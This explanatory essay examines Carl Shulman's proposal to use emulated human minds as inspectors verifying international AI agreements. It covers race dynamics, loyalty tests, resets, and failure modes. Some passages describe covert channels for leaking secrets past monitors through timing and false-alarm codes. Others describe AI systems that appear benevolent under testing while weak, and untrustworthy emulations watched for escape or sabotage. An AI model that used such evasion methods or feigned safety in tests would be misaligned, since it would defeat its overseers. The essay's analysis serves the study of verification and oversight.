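# Emulated minds as inspectors: Carl Shulman's proposal for verifying AI agreements

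## What problem was Shulman trying to solve?

Carl Shulman is a researcher who has written since the 2000s about the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In a few short papers between 2009 and 2011, he asked whether rival states could agree to hold back the most dangerous kinds of AI development, and how each could check that the others were complying. One of his suggestions was that software copies of human minds might serve as inspectors.

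Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, takes an arms control agreement to be only as strong as its verification. In a September study of 31 agreements, its researchers list ways verification can vary: how many inspection mechanisms there are, how much access inspectors get, whether the parties or an outside body carry out the inspections, and whether inspections happen automatically or on request.

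Whole brain emulation is hypothetical software that models a particular human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. "An emulation" is one running copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, introduced the technology through computational neuroscience, in which researchers build software models of particular features of the brain. Emulation would extend that work to the whole brain.

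An intelligence explosion is very rapid technical progress that begins when AI systems or emulations design their own successors. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a version in which one artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at or above human level across many kinds of task) works out how to build a smarter one, which then builds one smarter still. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI that accelerates research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

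### The 2009 paper and the dispute it entered

Shulman presented "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in July 2009. The paper is 1,836 words long, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later circulated the paper. Shulman gave the institute as his affiliation in 2011. The participant list of *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on coordination between great powers, places him at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He has written several papers with that institute's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

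In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) started from the worry that an intelligence explosion could happen too fast for biological humans to deliberate about it at length or supervise it. Several authors had therefore called for regulation to slow the field down. Various people who expected an explosion replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some of them cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman asked how far that analogy holds, given the differences between nuclear weapons and what he called "sapient software programs". He counted emulations among those programs, so the kind of agreement he had in mind would have to cover the same technology he later proposed to use for inspection.

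Sotala and Yampolskiy survey several calls for regulation. Richard Posner, an American judge, proposed in 2004 that a federal board review research projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Bill Hibbard wanted international regulation to ensure that AGIs would value the long-term well-being of humans. James Hughes favoured state agencies and global cooperation, on the model of earlier technologies, but he also thought that outlawing a technology would move it to other countries. This objection is stronger if the first country to build AGI gains an immense economic and military advantage, because restraint in one country may then give the others a reason to hurry.

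That objection is a good one against a rule that one country adopts alone. It is weaker against an international agreement, but only if each party can see that the others are complying. A government that cannot see this must still choose between trusting its rivals and racing them. The dispute over regulation therefore soon becomes a question about verification.

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy report two of the paper's arguments. Shulman thought that AGI might be so much more destabilising than anything before it that world leaders would cooperate more than they usually do. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast this with the view of Mark Gubrud, who argued that automation could make countries more self-reliant and cooperation much harder. Neither has much evidence for his view. Shulman also thought the technology might help with its own control, since narrow AI systems and early AGIs could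 search the data from mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs that somebody was building something more advanced. The forum essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* cites the paper in arguing that private developers will find it harder to stay hidden as governments get better at surveillance. The survey attributes the idea of machine inspectors to Shulman's 2010 paper, not to this one.

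### What a lead would be worth

Shulman published the fuller argument in April 2011 with Stuart Armstrong, who then worked at a company called InhibOx. Their extended abstract, written for a planned volume on the "singularity" (another name for the intelligence explosion), described how a race to an intelligence explosion would differ from the race to the atomic bomb.

Shulman and Armstrong put little weight on AI as a weapon in the ordinary sense. Drones matter, but a state that lags slightly in drone warfare can still deter its enemies with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried more that AI would speed up research. A state might run an AI version of the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), gain sole access to advanced systems for some months or years, and use them to accelerate all its other research. Rivals only a few months behind could end up many technological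 generations behind. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of that size was much more likely to let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than a lead of one generation was to be decisive.

If the century of progress in Forethought's scenario takes four years, research runs at 25 times its usual pace, and a rival six months behind is missing about twelve years of ordinary progress. The historical gaps between nuclear powers were much longer than six months. The first five tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union's four-year lag would equal a century of ordinary progress at the faster pace, and the Soviets needed extensive espionage to keep it that short. Britain had taken part in the Manhattan Project.

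Spying and exchange could narrow the gap in AI too. Shulman and Armstrong listed the balance between a project's internal growth and the spread of its technology as something the full paper would have to examine.

There is also a serious objection to the claim that being many generations ahead would be enough to disarm a nuclear power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists reasons to doubt this even for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. A state can keep its nuclear command systems physically cut off from outside networks, which defeats many cyberattacks. Stranger methods, such as swarms of miniature drones that jam missile launchers, would probably miss some launchers and leave dozens of warheads usable. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from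 Perry World House and RAND, also considers whether AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mostly spread destructive power more widely.

If the sceptics are right, a state would gain less by winning the race, so an agreement to prevent the race would be worth somewhat less. But a state that cheated would also remain exposed to punishment, which would make the agreement easier to enforce.

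### Who bears the risk of an accident

The atomic bomb was dangerous mainly when used, but before the first test, Manhattan Project scientists wondered whether it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. A more formal analysis agreed, but it came only after the tests, and Shulman and Armstrong remark that it would have protected nobody if the answer had been different. They concluded from the episode that history contains very little evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe.

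Shulman and Armstrong argued that, with AI, development itself carries that danger. They relied on Steve Omohundro's argument that more resources and better defences against attack would help most systems reach their goals, even if those goals were very different. A system could therefore appear benevolent in safety tests while it was weak and do great harm once it was powerful. They thought that with plenty of time and a careful central effort, developers could very probably avoid the risk by abandoning dangerous lines of work for safer ones.

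A race takes that time away. The winner gets most of the benefits of finishing first, but everyone on Earth shares the risk of an accident, so each state has an incentive to cut corners. For instance, a state could use more computing power to run AI systems faster or in greater numbers, which would speed up progress but leave humans unable to supervise the work in detail. Shulman and Armstrong added that the powers most optimistic about the risk, or least concerned about it, would be the most likely to take the lead.

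The 2011 abstract promised a game-theoretic model in which the chance of catastrophe depends on

- the number of competitors,
- the amount of random noise in development times,
- the rate at which a competitor can trade safety for speed, and
- how strongly the competitors prefer that safe AI comes first.

"Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a model of this type. Its abstract, reproduced in the forum post *AI arms race*, describes several teams that each want to build the first AI and can skimp on precautions to do so. The authors solve for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of caution. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill.

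Surprisingly, information also raises the danger in the model. Inspections that show each government how close its rivals are could therefore make a race worse, unless an agreement also stops governments from acting on what they learn.

### Why an agreement would be hard to check

An agreement on AI is more valuable than one on nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong judged the added threat from one more nuclear power bearable, because deterrence has been fairly stable and the existing powers protect their allies. But an AI system capable of starting an intelligence explosion endangers every state as soon as somebody builds it, either through an accident or through the dominance it gives its owner.

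The first difficulty is deciding what an AI agreement should prohibit. AI is a dual-use technology, and its incremental advances bring economic and humanitarian gains that people can already see, whereas in 2011 the danger was distant and speculative. Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They had more hope for an agreement that avoided a race, allowed slower development under stricter safety measures, and shared the benefits among all the powers.

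Dual use is a problem for inspectors as well as politicians. In a June commentary, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) contrasts sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips that can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A chemical weapons inspector can check whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which takes expertise. People with that expertise are expensive to hire. Senior engineers at the frontier of AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million a year, compared with roughly $80,000 to $130,000 for international nuclear and chemical inspectors.

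Inspectors also need to know where to look. Nuclear verification works as well as it does because a bomb needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. All but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. They declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors check the accounts by taking measurements on site, checking a facility's layout and using surveillance.

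Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, both of which are everywhere. They concluded that verification would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientific personnel and computers across the whole territory of every participating state. The need to monitor personnel explains why Shulman's line of thought leads towards lie detection and loyalty tests. If the forbidden activity consists largely of people thinking and writing code, an inspector needs some way to learn what those people know.

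This part of the 2011 argument has aged least well. Sotala and Yampolskiy already noted that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which lighter surveillance might detect. Baker goes further, arguing that where AI development depends on thousands of highly specialised chips, suitable preparations could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. The pessimism of 2011 still applies to projects small enough not to need so many of these chips.

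Chips do not solve the separate problem of timing. *AI Verification* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes the American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze's standard that a country must detect any militarily significant violation of a treaty early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Other states can punish a nuclear violation after the fact, but Shulman and Armstrong warned that a covert intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. By the arithmetic above, an inspector who visited every six months might find that twelve years of progress had taken place since the last visit.

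Even a suspicion of cheating could do damage. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the economist James Miller argued that because a secret programme would be easy to run, most states might violate a treaty that all of them would prefer to see kept. He suggested that a state that believed it was losing the race might even launch a nuclear first strike. Verification therefore has to reassure honest parties as well as catch dishonest ones. It also has to protect the parties' secrets, which is difficult because many experts hold that checking an AI system requires full access to its software.

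Shulman and Armstrong saw one way the problem might become tractable. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules from then on, and the world would have a chance to "go slow" on the steps that followed. This offers little comfort, because it assumes that someone has already won the first stage of the race safely, and it leaves the losers with enforcement by the winner rather than a check they could trust. The 2009 idea of using AI to analyse surveillance could help at an earlier stage, but only if governments and citizens tolerated the surveillance. Shulman's 2010 paper makes a more ambitious suggestion, an inspector that could look at everything a state was doing, including its secrets, but could report only whether the state had broken the treaty.

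## How would emulated minds inspect or detect lies?

Shulman gave this suggestion a single paragraph of about 210 words in the 2010 paper. Most of the method for choosing the inspectors comes from an earlier passage in the same paper, on how to produce emulations with trustworthy motives. Lie detectors appear in neither passage. It helps to keep three ideas apart:

- An emulation could be the inspector. It would watch what a state does and report violations.
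- An emulation could be the thing under inspection. Because it is software, examiners could look inside it for signs of deceit.
- Examiners could use better lie detectors on living officials.

### What each text supports

The abstract of Shulman's 2009 paper mentions emulations only as one of two forms that highly capable software might take, the other being software that engineers design from scratch. It does not mention inspectors or lie detection. People discussing the paper online have credited it with suggesting lie detection and other advanced transparency measures, and questioned whether governments would tolerate them. That worry makes more sense for living officials and scientists than for software, so the suggestion probably concerned people. But this account is second-hand and describes no method, so the 2010 paper is the one to cite for the inspection scheme. Shulman and Armstrong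 (2011) discussed monitoring scientists but proposed neither emulated inspectors nor lie detectors.

The 2010 paper clearly supports using emulations as inspectors, but only partly supports using them as subjects of inspection. Shulman thought examiners could learn an emulation's loyalties partly by "direct observation" of its software, but he was describing how to produce a trustworthy emulation, not how to question a suspect about a secret programme. In the treaty scheme, the monitors would also "observe and test" every citizen in the world for violations. If many of those citizens were emulations, the tests could include examining their software, though Shulman did not suggest this. The paper does not discuss lie detection for living people.

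Even with little ability to read an emulation's mind, examiners could check it for lies by questioning identical copies started from the same saved state. They could put a question to one copy, then put the same question in different circumstances to a fresh copy that has no memory of the first session. A human official who takes a lie detector test remembers it and can prepare for the next one. Anna Salamon described this kind of repeated testing in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk on joint work with Shulman. Salamon compared the arrangement to a panopticon, a structure that makes people behave more predictably, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out. The talk was about safe AI research, not treaties.

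Resetting also suggests a hybrid, not found in any of these texts, in which a government could emulate one of its own officials and let a rival question the copy. The copy would know the official's secrets, so the government would want to restrict its answers severely, and would then need most of the safeguards in Shulman's inspection scheme.

### Choosing and testing the inspectors

Shulman's scheme assumes two states that distrust each other, each governed by emulations from its own superorganism, his term for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A lineage is all the copies that descend from one original. The two governments want a treaty to restrict dangerous technology and need a way to enforce it.

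Each government sends inspectors copied from its own lineage, so neither has to accept the other's assurances about how carefully it tested them. Each still has to believe that selection and testing will keep its own inspectors loyal abroad, and that the software around foreign inspectors, along with limits on what they can send, will stop them from carrying its secrets home.

A lineage starts with one person chosen for emulation, so a poor choice would give every inspector the same fault. The most troublesome fault would be a fear of deletion, because the scheme deletes each inspector after a short period of work. An inspector that wanted to survive would have a reason to escape or bargain with its hosts.

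Shulman thought suitable people exist. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological connectedness or continuity is what matters, rather than personal identity. They might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death for a country.

Shulman's evidence included a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman acknowledged that this question covers only somebody who continues as a later copy. An inspector facing deletion would not continue in this way, because its replacement comes from the snapshot and remembers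 nothing of the shift. The survey is therefore weak evidence that inspectors would not resist deletion.

Next, examiners would test copies of the chosen emulation. Shulman listed exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software. He did not explain what each would catch, but each can make up for a weakness in the others. Psychological tests would reveal unsuitable motives that a candidate hides poorly. A careful candidate could give the expected answers, so examiners would also stage situations, such as a fake bribe from the host government, to see how the candidate acted. If a clever candidate suspected that the bribe was fake and hid its disloyalty, examiners might detect the suspicion or the disloyalty by observing the software.

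All this depends on whether anyone could tell if a running brain emulation was loyal. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists a December 2012 talk by Shulman called "Could We Use Untrustworthy Human Brain Emulations to Make Trustworthy Ones?", and the title suggests he did not consider the question settled.

Once a copy passes, the examiners save its state. Every copy made from that snapshot starts with the same motives, so the government does not have to test each inspector separately and risk passing a bad one. In a passage about ordinary work, Shulman also suggested taking a new snapshot after an emulation has learned a job. A government could likewise train one inspector in AI engineering and then run as many copies as its computers allowed, which would ease the shortage of affordable experts that human inspection agencies face.

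### Keeping the host's secrets

Copies from each lineage then work as a joint team inside the state under inspection, because the host's copies alone could cover up a violation and the rival's alone could invent one.

The team runs inside an open-source program that protects the emulations from tampering, since a host with access to the computers could otherwise rewrite an inspector's memories or loyalties. Each government can check the program's code for hidden ways to edit the inspectors, and the host can check it for hidden ways to send data out. However, reading the code doesn't prove that the computer on site is running it.

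All the members can inspect the sensory feeds that enter the system, so a host cannot show its own copies one scene and the rival's copies another. If an inspector makes a false accusation, another member can check it against the same evidence. "Members" must mean members of the team, because governments that could watch the feeds would see the secrets directly, which would make the limits on messages pointless.

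Messages out of the system must be short and public. Shulman wanted them short because a long report could hide a coded weapon design in its choice of words. Making them public prevents a private tip to one government and lets the host see exactly what has left its territory.

Each member of the team has an independent way to alert the outside world. If they all shared one alarm, one lineage could block another's report, or the host could silence the whole team by cutting one line.

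### Why the scheme resets its inspectors

The remaining safeguard is reversion, which means ending a running copy and replacing it with a fresh one from the saved state. An inspector who spends months among foreign engineers may come to sympathise with them or to resent its own government, and it will learn more and more about their work. Reversion removes both the new loyalties and the new knowledge, because the inspector acquired them after the state was saved and they exist only in the running copy.

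Shulman introduced the point about values in his general discussion of superorganisms, whose members could agree to be deleted before their values diverged. In the treaty scheme, he applied reversion to secrets. Inspection usually involves a transparency-security trade-off, because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets to a rival. Human inspectors can promise to keep those secrets, but they still remember them. With reversion, a state could admit foreign monitors without fear that a rival would use what they learned to attack it, except as punishment for a violation.

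Salamon joked that "Big Brother" could reboot people from disk to keep their goals from changing. Shulman warned that copies with fixed values could staff a permanent totalitarian state.

Reversion cannot recover a secret that leaks before the deletion, or undo the damage if an inspector changes sides mid-shift. Shorter shifts reduce both risks, but Shulman asked for regular reversion without suggesting an interval.

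The interval would have to take account of how fast the emulations run. Salamon argued in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that emulations running at high speed and in many copies would make it easier to monitor later, less humanlike AI systems. At 100 times human speed, an inspector would experience an eight-hour shift as 800 hours, or just over 33 days. The extra time to examine a site would help with the worry that a violator could race ahead between visits, but the inspector's values can also drift in that time. A limit on shifts should therefore be set in the time the inspector experiences rather than clock time.

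Frequent resets might also make the team miss a violation that builds up slowly, because a fresh copy cannot compare today's site with yesterday's. The team could save a new snapshot that included its notes, but then the host's secrets would accumulate in the snapshot.

### An illustration with numbers

Shulman gave no figures for any of this, so the numbers below are only an illustration. Suppose one state has 100 sites. Each site has two monitors, one from each lineage, and works three shifts a day. At the end of a shift, each monitor sends one bit, meaning "compliant" or "violation". The most that the monitors can send in a day is

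100 × 2 × 3 = 600 bits.

An AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits. At 600 bits a day, the monitors would need more than 36 million years to send a stolen copy home, even if every one of them were a spy.

That bound holds only if information leaves solely through the content of the verdicts. If a monitor can choose when to send a verdict, the timing also carries information. An eight-hour shift contains 28,800 seconds, so choosing among them adds nearly 15 bits to each verdict and raises the daily maximum from 600 bits to almost 9,500. The treaty could close this channel by requiring that every verdict be released at a fixed time. Physical theft is a worse problem, because a limit on messages does not stop a technician from walking out with a copy of a running monitor and everything it has seen.

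A small leak can also matter. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a state's missile crews are on alert. A government could agree on the question with its inspector before taking the snapshot, and the inspector could answer by raising a false alarm or staying silent. Even short messages could carry a code of this kind, and ten bits would be enough to identify one of 1,024 hiding places.

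Spies who used false alarms in this way would have to worry about attracting attention. Suppose that an honest monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of shifts. The average information in a yes-or-no signal that has probability *p* of being "yes" is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which comes to about 0.0114 bits when *p* is 0.001. Spies who kept to the normal alarm rate could therefore send only about 7 bits a day through all 600 verdicts. That would protect a trillion-parameter model very well, but it would not protect the answer to a single well-chosen question.

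The monitors also have to catch violations. If each of the two misses 10% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. But the monitors watch the same feeds, so a host that fakes a feed can fool both. If 5% of violations involve a trick that defeats both monitors, and each still misses 10% overall with its other errors independent, the share that both miss rises to a little over 5%.

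Adding more copies from the same two snapshots would not help much, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Waiting for the next shift would not help much either if the fresh copies saw the same faked evidence and reasoned about it in the same way.

False alarms are the other difficulty. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 600 verdicts a day would produce an average of 0.6 false alarms a day, or about 219 a year. If real violations happen once a year or less, nearly every alarm will be false. A treaty would therefore need a procedure for checking alarms before punishing anyone. Shulman mentioned punishment for violations but no such procedure.

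Acting only when both monitors at a site report a violation would reduce false alarms to an average of one in about nine years, if their false alarms are independent. But it would also raise the chance of missing a real violation from 1% to 19%, even with honest monitors and no shared blind spots, because either monitor's mistake would be enough to prevent action. A dishonest lineage could do more damage, since the host's own copies could block every accusation against their government, and the independent alarms in Shulman's proposal would no longer be a safeguard.

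## What must be true for the proposal to work?

### Emulations would have to come before the AI

Emulated inspectors can help restrain AI only if they exist before the AI that a treaty would forbid. Shulman relied on a 2008 roadmap in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that human emulation might be feasible by mid-century.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since that roadmap and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Complete connectomes, maps of an animal's neurons and the connections between them, exist only for small animals. The largest is the adult fruit fly's, with roughly 140,000 neurons. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Researchers have also imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the whole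 brain, but have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Brain mapping is getting cheaper. The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron heading towards $1 by 2030, which would still put a human brain at $86 billion. Much of the expense is human labour. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the automated tracing would add $7–21 billion. Better AI could remove much of the cost of correction, but the emulations would then arrive after that AI.

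Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of it. Models of the whole fly brain predict how some circuits respond during feeding and grooming, and worm models reproduce a few behaviours. Supercomputers can run networks approaching the size of a human brain, and *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). But the human-scale simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed use simplified neurons, and most models leave out the chemical signals that adjust how circuits behave. *ApproxBrain* (2026) adds that even a complete wiring diagram does not show which neurons are enough to produce a given computation.

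Forecasts of when a human brain could be emulated vary widely. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported in May 2026 that fly and zebrafish emulations could be three to eight years away and a human one "a few decades". *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a functional digital twin of the human brain twenty years away. Schons guesses the late 2040s, if emulation of a much smaller brain succeeds first, and adds that he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years.

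Neuroscientists in general are more doubtful. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them. The median respondent expected a worm emulation around 2045 and a human one around 2125, and the median estimate of the chance that anyone could ever build an emulation from a preserved brain was about 40%. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, so the sample may be unrepresentative, but mid-century now looks optimistic.

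A treaty on AI is needed sooner than that. In an online discussion of his 2010 paper, Shulman appears to have replied that emulation probably would not come first, and that he was exploring what would follow if it did. In the 2011 talk, Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AGI might build the emulations, which would be one way round the problem. Governments would then need some other form of verification to hold AI at that level until emulated inspectors could take over.

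Even an early emulation would be dangerous, since Shulman thought emulations were among the programs that might start an intelligence explosion. Salamon called emulation "not a stable state", because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than human ones. If they ran at 1,000 times human speed, a project with a four-year lead would have 4,000 years of thinking time. Salamon hoped the leader would use that time to work on safety, and thought that on balance emulation probably improved humanity's chances. But a government could instead use it to build what the treaty forbids, so the treaty would have to limit emulations too, including copies of its own inspectors.

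Speeding up emulation alone is not easy either. Salamon named computing hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as its main inputs, and acknowledged that all three also speed up brain-like AI.

### What loyalty tests can show

The tests assume that examiners have a real emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. Such an inspector might pass every test that resembled its training and then behave differently in a foreign laboratory.

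Even an accurate copy could suspect that it was being tested. Like the AI systems that worried Shulman and Armstrong, a disloyal copy would have reason to behave well while it was weak. Resetting the copy doesn't make a test more convincing.

The tests might still deter a copy with secret aims. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 chances to betray its government are staged and that the copy can't tell which one is real. Betrayal then makes sense only if the gain from success is more than 999 times the loss from being caught. Deletion is a small loss to an inspector chosen because it doesn't mind deletion, but its government would also discard the saved state, and with it every copy that shared the same secret aims, which is a more serious loss.

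This reasoning fails if the inspector can tell a real inspection from a test. A foreign laboratory may contain working designs that the inspector's own government doesn't have and so could not have faked. Earlier tests would then be least useful for predicting how an inspector will behave at the most secret sites.

Direct observation of the software would help here. Examiners could record every value in an emulation, whereas no method yet records the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any living brain at the same time. They would still have to recognize disloyalty in the recording, and that ability is a long way off, because neuroscientists cannot yet reliably infer what a circuit does from its structure.

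Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considered the possibility that the first useful emulations would be untrustworthy. They might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs that developers had gradually altered to work better, rather than copies of people chosen for their stability and ethics. A state that waited for better emulations could lose an enormous advantage to one that did not. Shulman proposed having the untrustworthy emulations do the research needed to make trustworthy ones, while humans watched for escape or sabotage.

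Supervision limits how much time this saves. Shulman noted that trustworthy emulations on hardware a hundred times faster could do a development team's work about a hundred times faster, apart from other bottlenecks. If humans must do 5% of the work at their own pace, the overall speed-up falls to

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/100) ≈ 17 times.

That is still a large gain, which supports Shulman's conclusion that supervised emulations could greatly accelerate research. It is less reassuring for a treaty, because a disloyal emulation that helped design the loyalty tests could leave a gap for later copies to use, and the government relying on those tests would also be in a race.

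Without emulations, examiners would have to question living people, and the evidence that brain scans could detect their lies was weak when Greely and Illes reviewed it in *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection* (2007). The company Cephos had advertised accuracy above 90%. In one early experiment, volunteers lied about a playing card, and 18 of the 23 who started produced usable results. Only one of the studies addressed countermeasures. Several of its subjects had improvised some, apparently without effect, but an official trained by an intelligence service would be harder to catch.

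Those results are too old to show how well newer methods work. But even 90% accuracy would be poor for screening. If 10 out of 1,000 scientists worked on a secret programme, a test that was right 90% of the time for both those 10 and the other 990 would correctly flag 9 people and wrongly flag 99.

### The inspectors' own computers

If the inspected state owns the building, supplies the electricity and installs the cameras, it may be able to fool the whole joint team at once. Before the inspectors can verify anything, their own government has to verify their sensors and the computers they run on.

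Unlike human inspectors, emulations could also be copied and searched for weaknesses. A host that managed to copy one could put the copy through thousands of conversations, resetting it each time, until an argument or deception worked, and then use the same approach on the inspector in service. The inspector's own side would rely on the same kind of repeated testing to establish that it could be trusted.

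The best reply is that verifying the machines that house the inspectors is a much smaller task than verifying a country. Two governments could build the machines together, examine them before installation and keep them under joint guard. But the Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre. The example treaty with 100 sites might need 200 data centres for its inspectors alone, although later hardware and software could shrink them. These data centres might also be able to train or run the AI that the treaty restricts, so someone would have to inspect them too.

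### Secret sites and slow responses

Inspectors can report only on the places they visit, so a state could hide an AI project from them elsewhere. In the discussion under Brian Tomasik's 2013 post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, James Miller, the economist who feared that most states would break an AI treaty, imagined an American president who considers letting the United States and China monitor each other's AI projects. The president rejects the idea because each side would show the other a fake programme and continue the real one in secret. In this scenario, the real Chinese programme has only twenty software engineers.

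Accurate inspectors do little about violations at sites they don't watch. If monitors catch 99% of violations at the sites they watch, but half of all violations happen elsewhere, they catch 49.5% overall. Shulman proposed watching people as well as places. Within a single country, he imagined perhaps one monitoring copy for each of the other residents. Such coverage could find twenty engineers working in a basement, but it would be impractical while a single emulation needs a data centre.

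An alarm also has to lead to action in time. At the pace in Forethought's scenario, two months of arguing over an alarm would give the violator time to make progress that ordinarily takes more than four years. In Shulman's setting, emulations run both governments and could deliberate as fast as the inspectors work, an advantage that a treaty between human governments would lack.

The same setting weakens the threat of punishment, however. Shulman described a surprise attack that destroys a rival but brings retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. A superorganism could replace the lost members from saved states, and might regard their loss as no worse than everyday deletion. Such governments would have less to fear from war, and so less reason to keep a treaty that relied on the threat of it.

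### Would governments agree to it?

Commenters on Tomasik's post disagreed about whether to expect cooperation. One expected none, because they thought AI research resembled a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does. Tomasik replied that many real prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, which gives the parties a reason to keep their word, and that an international body could pay states to comply. Another commenter suggested changing the incentives through explicit agreements and surveillance.

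The reply was that surveillance would have to stop the most powerful governments from secretly doing something that might eventually need only "a few programmers in a few rooms". Another commenter agreed, and doubted that governments would accept such scrutiny "even when the future of the galaxy is at stake".

History gives some support to the doubters. A later version of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms control agreement had stopped the United States from pursuing a technological change it wanted and could make. Greenwood allowed that limits on the number of warheads per missile might have held back Soviet programmes. The essay also quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thought that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI-driven weapons. But Tomasik cited the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons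 and blinding lasers as evidence that states sometimes give up whole classes of weapon.

Emulated inspectors would remove one important reason for refusing inspections, the fear that a rival will learn military secrets. They would not satisfy a government that objects to foreign monitors on principle, and they would make matters worse for citizens who do not want to be observed and tested. A government that intends to cheat would also object, but it could publicly give either of these reasons. Its rivals could therefore infer little about its intentions from its refusal.

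### Hanson's case against shared loyalty

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulation Shulman had drawn on, disputed the 2010 paper. Hanson observed that evolution and human organisations both produce strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain at scale. Values may not sit in a separate part of a mind where examiners can easily check them, and finding and removing differences could take a lot of work. He also doubted that most of the benefits required shared values, since farmers and firms have long coordinated through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could, for example, agree before its creation to the terms on which its life would end.

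Contracts are a weak substitute between rival states because no court can enforce them. Shulman wanted joint inspection teams to fill that gap. Hanson's doubt that loyalty would extend to a whole civilisation is more convincing, but an inspectorate needs much less than that. In a note added to the post, Hanson accepted that copies of one intensively trained emulation would find it easier to coordinate on values.

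Hanson also argued that short-lived copies of a single original would innovate less, because what different copies learn in different jobs may be hard to merge. This problem matters less for inspectors than for an economy, because inspectors all do the same job and the scheme erases their knowledge on purpose.

A reader of Hanson's post replied that the members of a superorganism can differ about everything else as long as they all put the group's needs above their own lives. If so, the examiners would have less to check, but it would be no easier for them to be confident in their findings. Another online reply was that parts of a large system can communicate so easily that they won't drift far apart. That may be true of an economy, but the treaty scheme deliberately isolates its inspectors.

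### Deletion and political power

In the example with 100 sites, the scheme would delete 600 emulations a day, or 219,000 a year. If the inspectors ran at 100 times human speed, the deletions would erase nearly 55 years of experience every day.

Whether this is a moral problem depends partly on whether emulations have experiences, a question Shulman set aside. A reader on Asimov Press asked Schons whether an emulation faithful enough to be useful in experiments would deserve the same ethical protection as a biological human. Schons shared the intuition that researchers would have to deal with such questions if emulation research became sophisticated enough. The worry is hard to dismiss here because the scheme requires inspectors with human judgement and loyalties.

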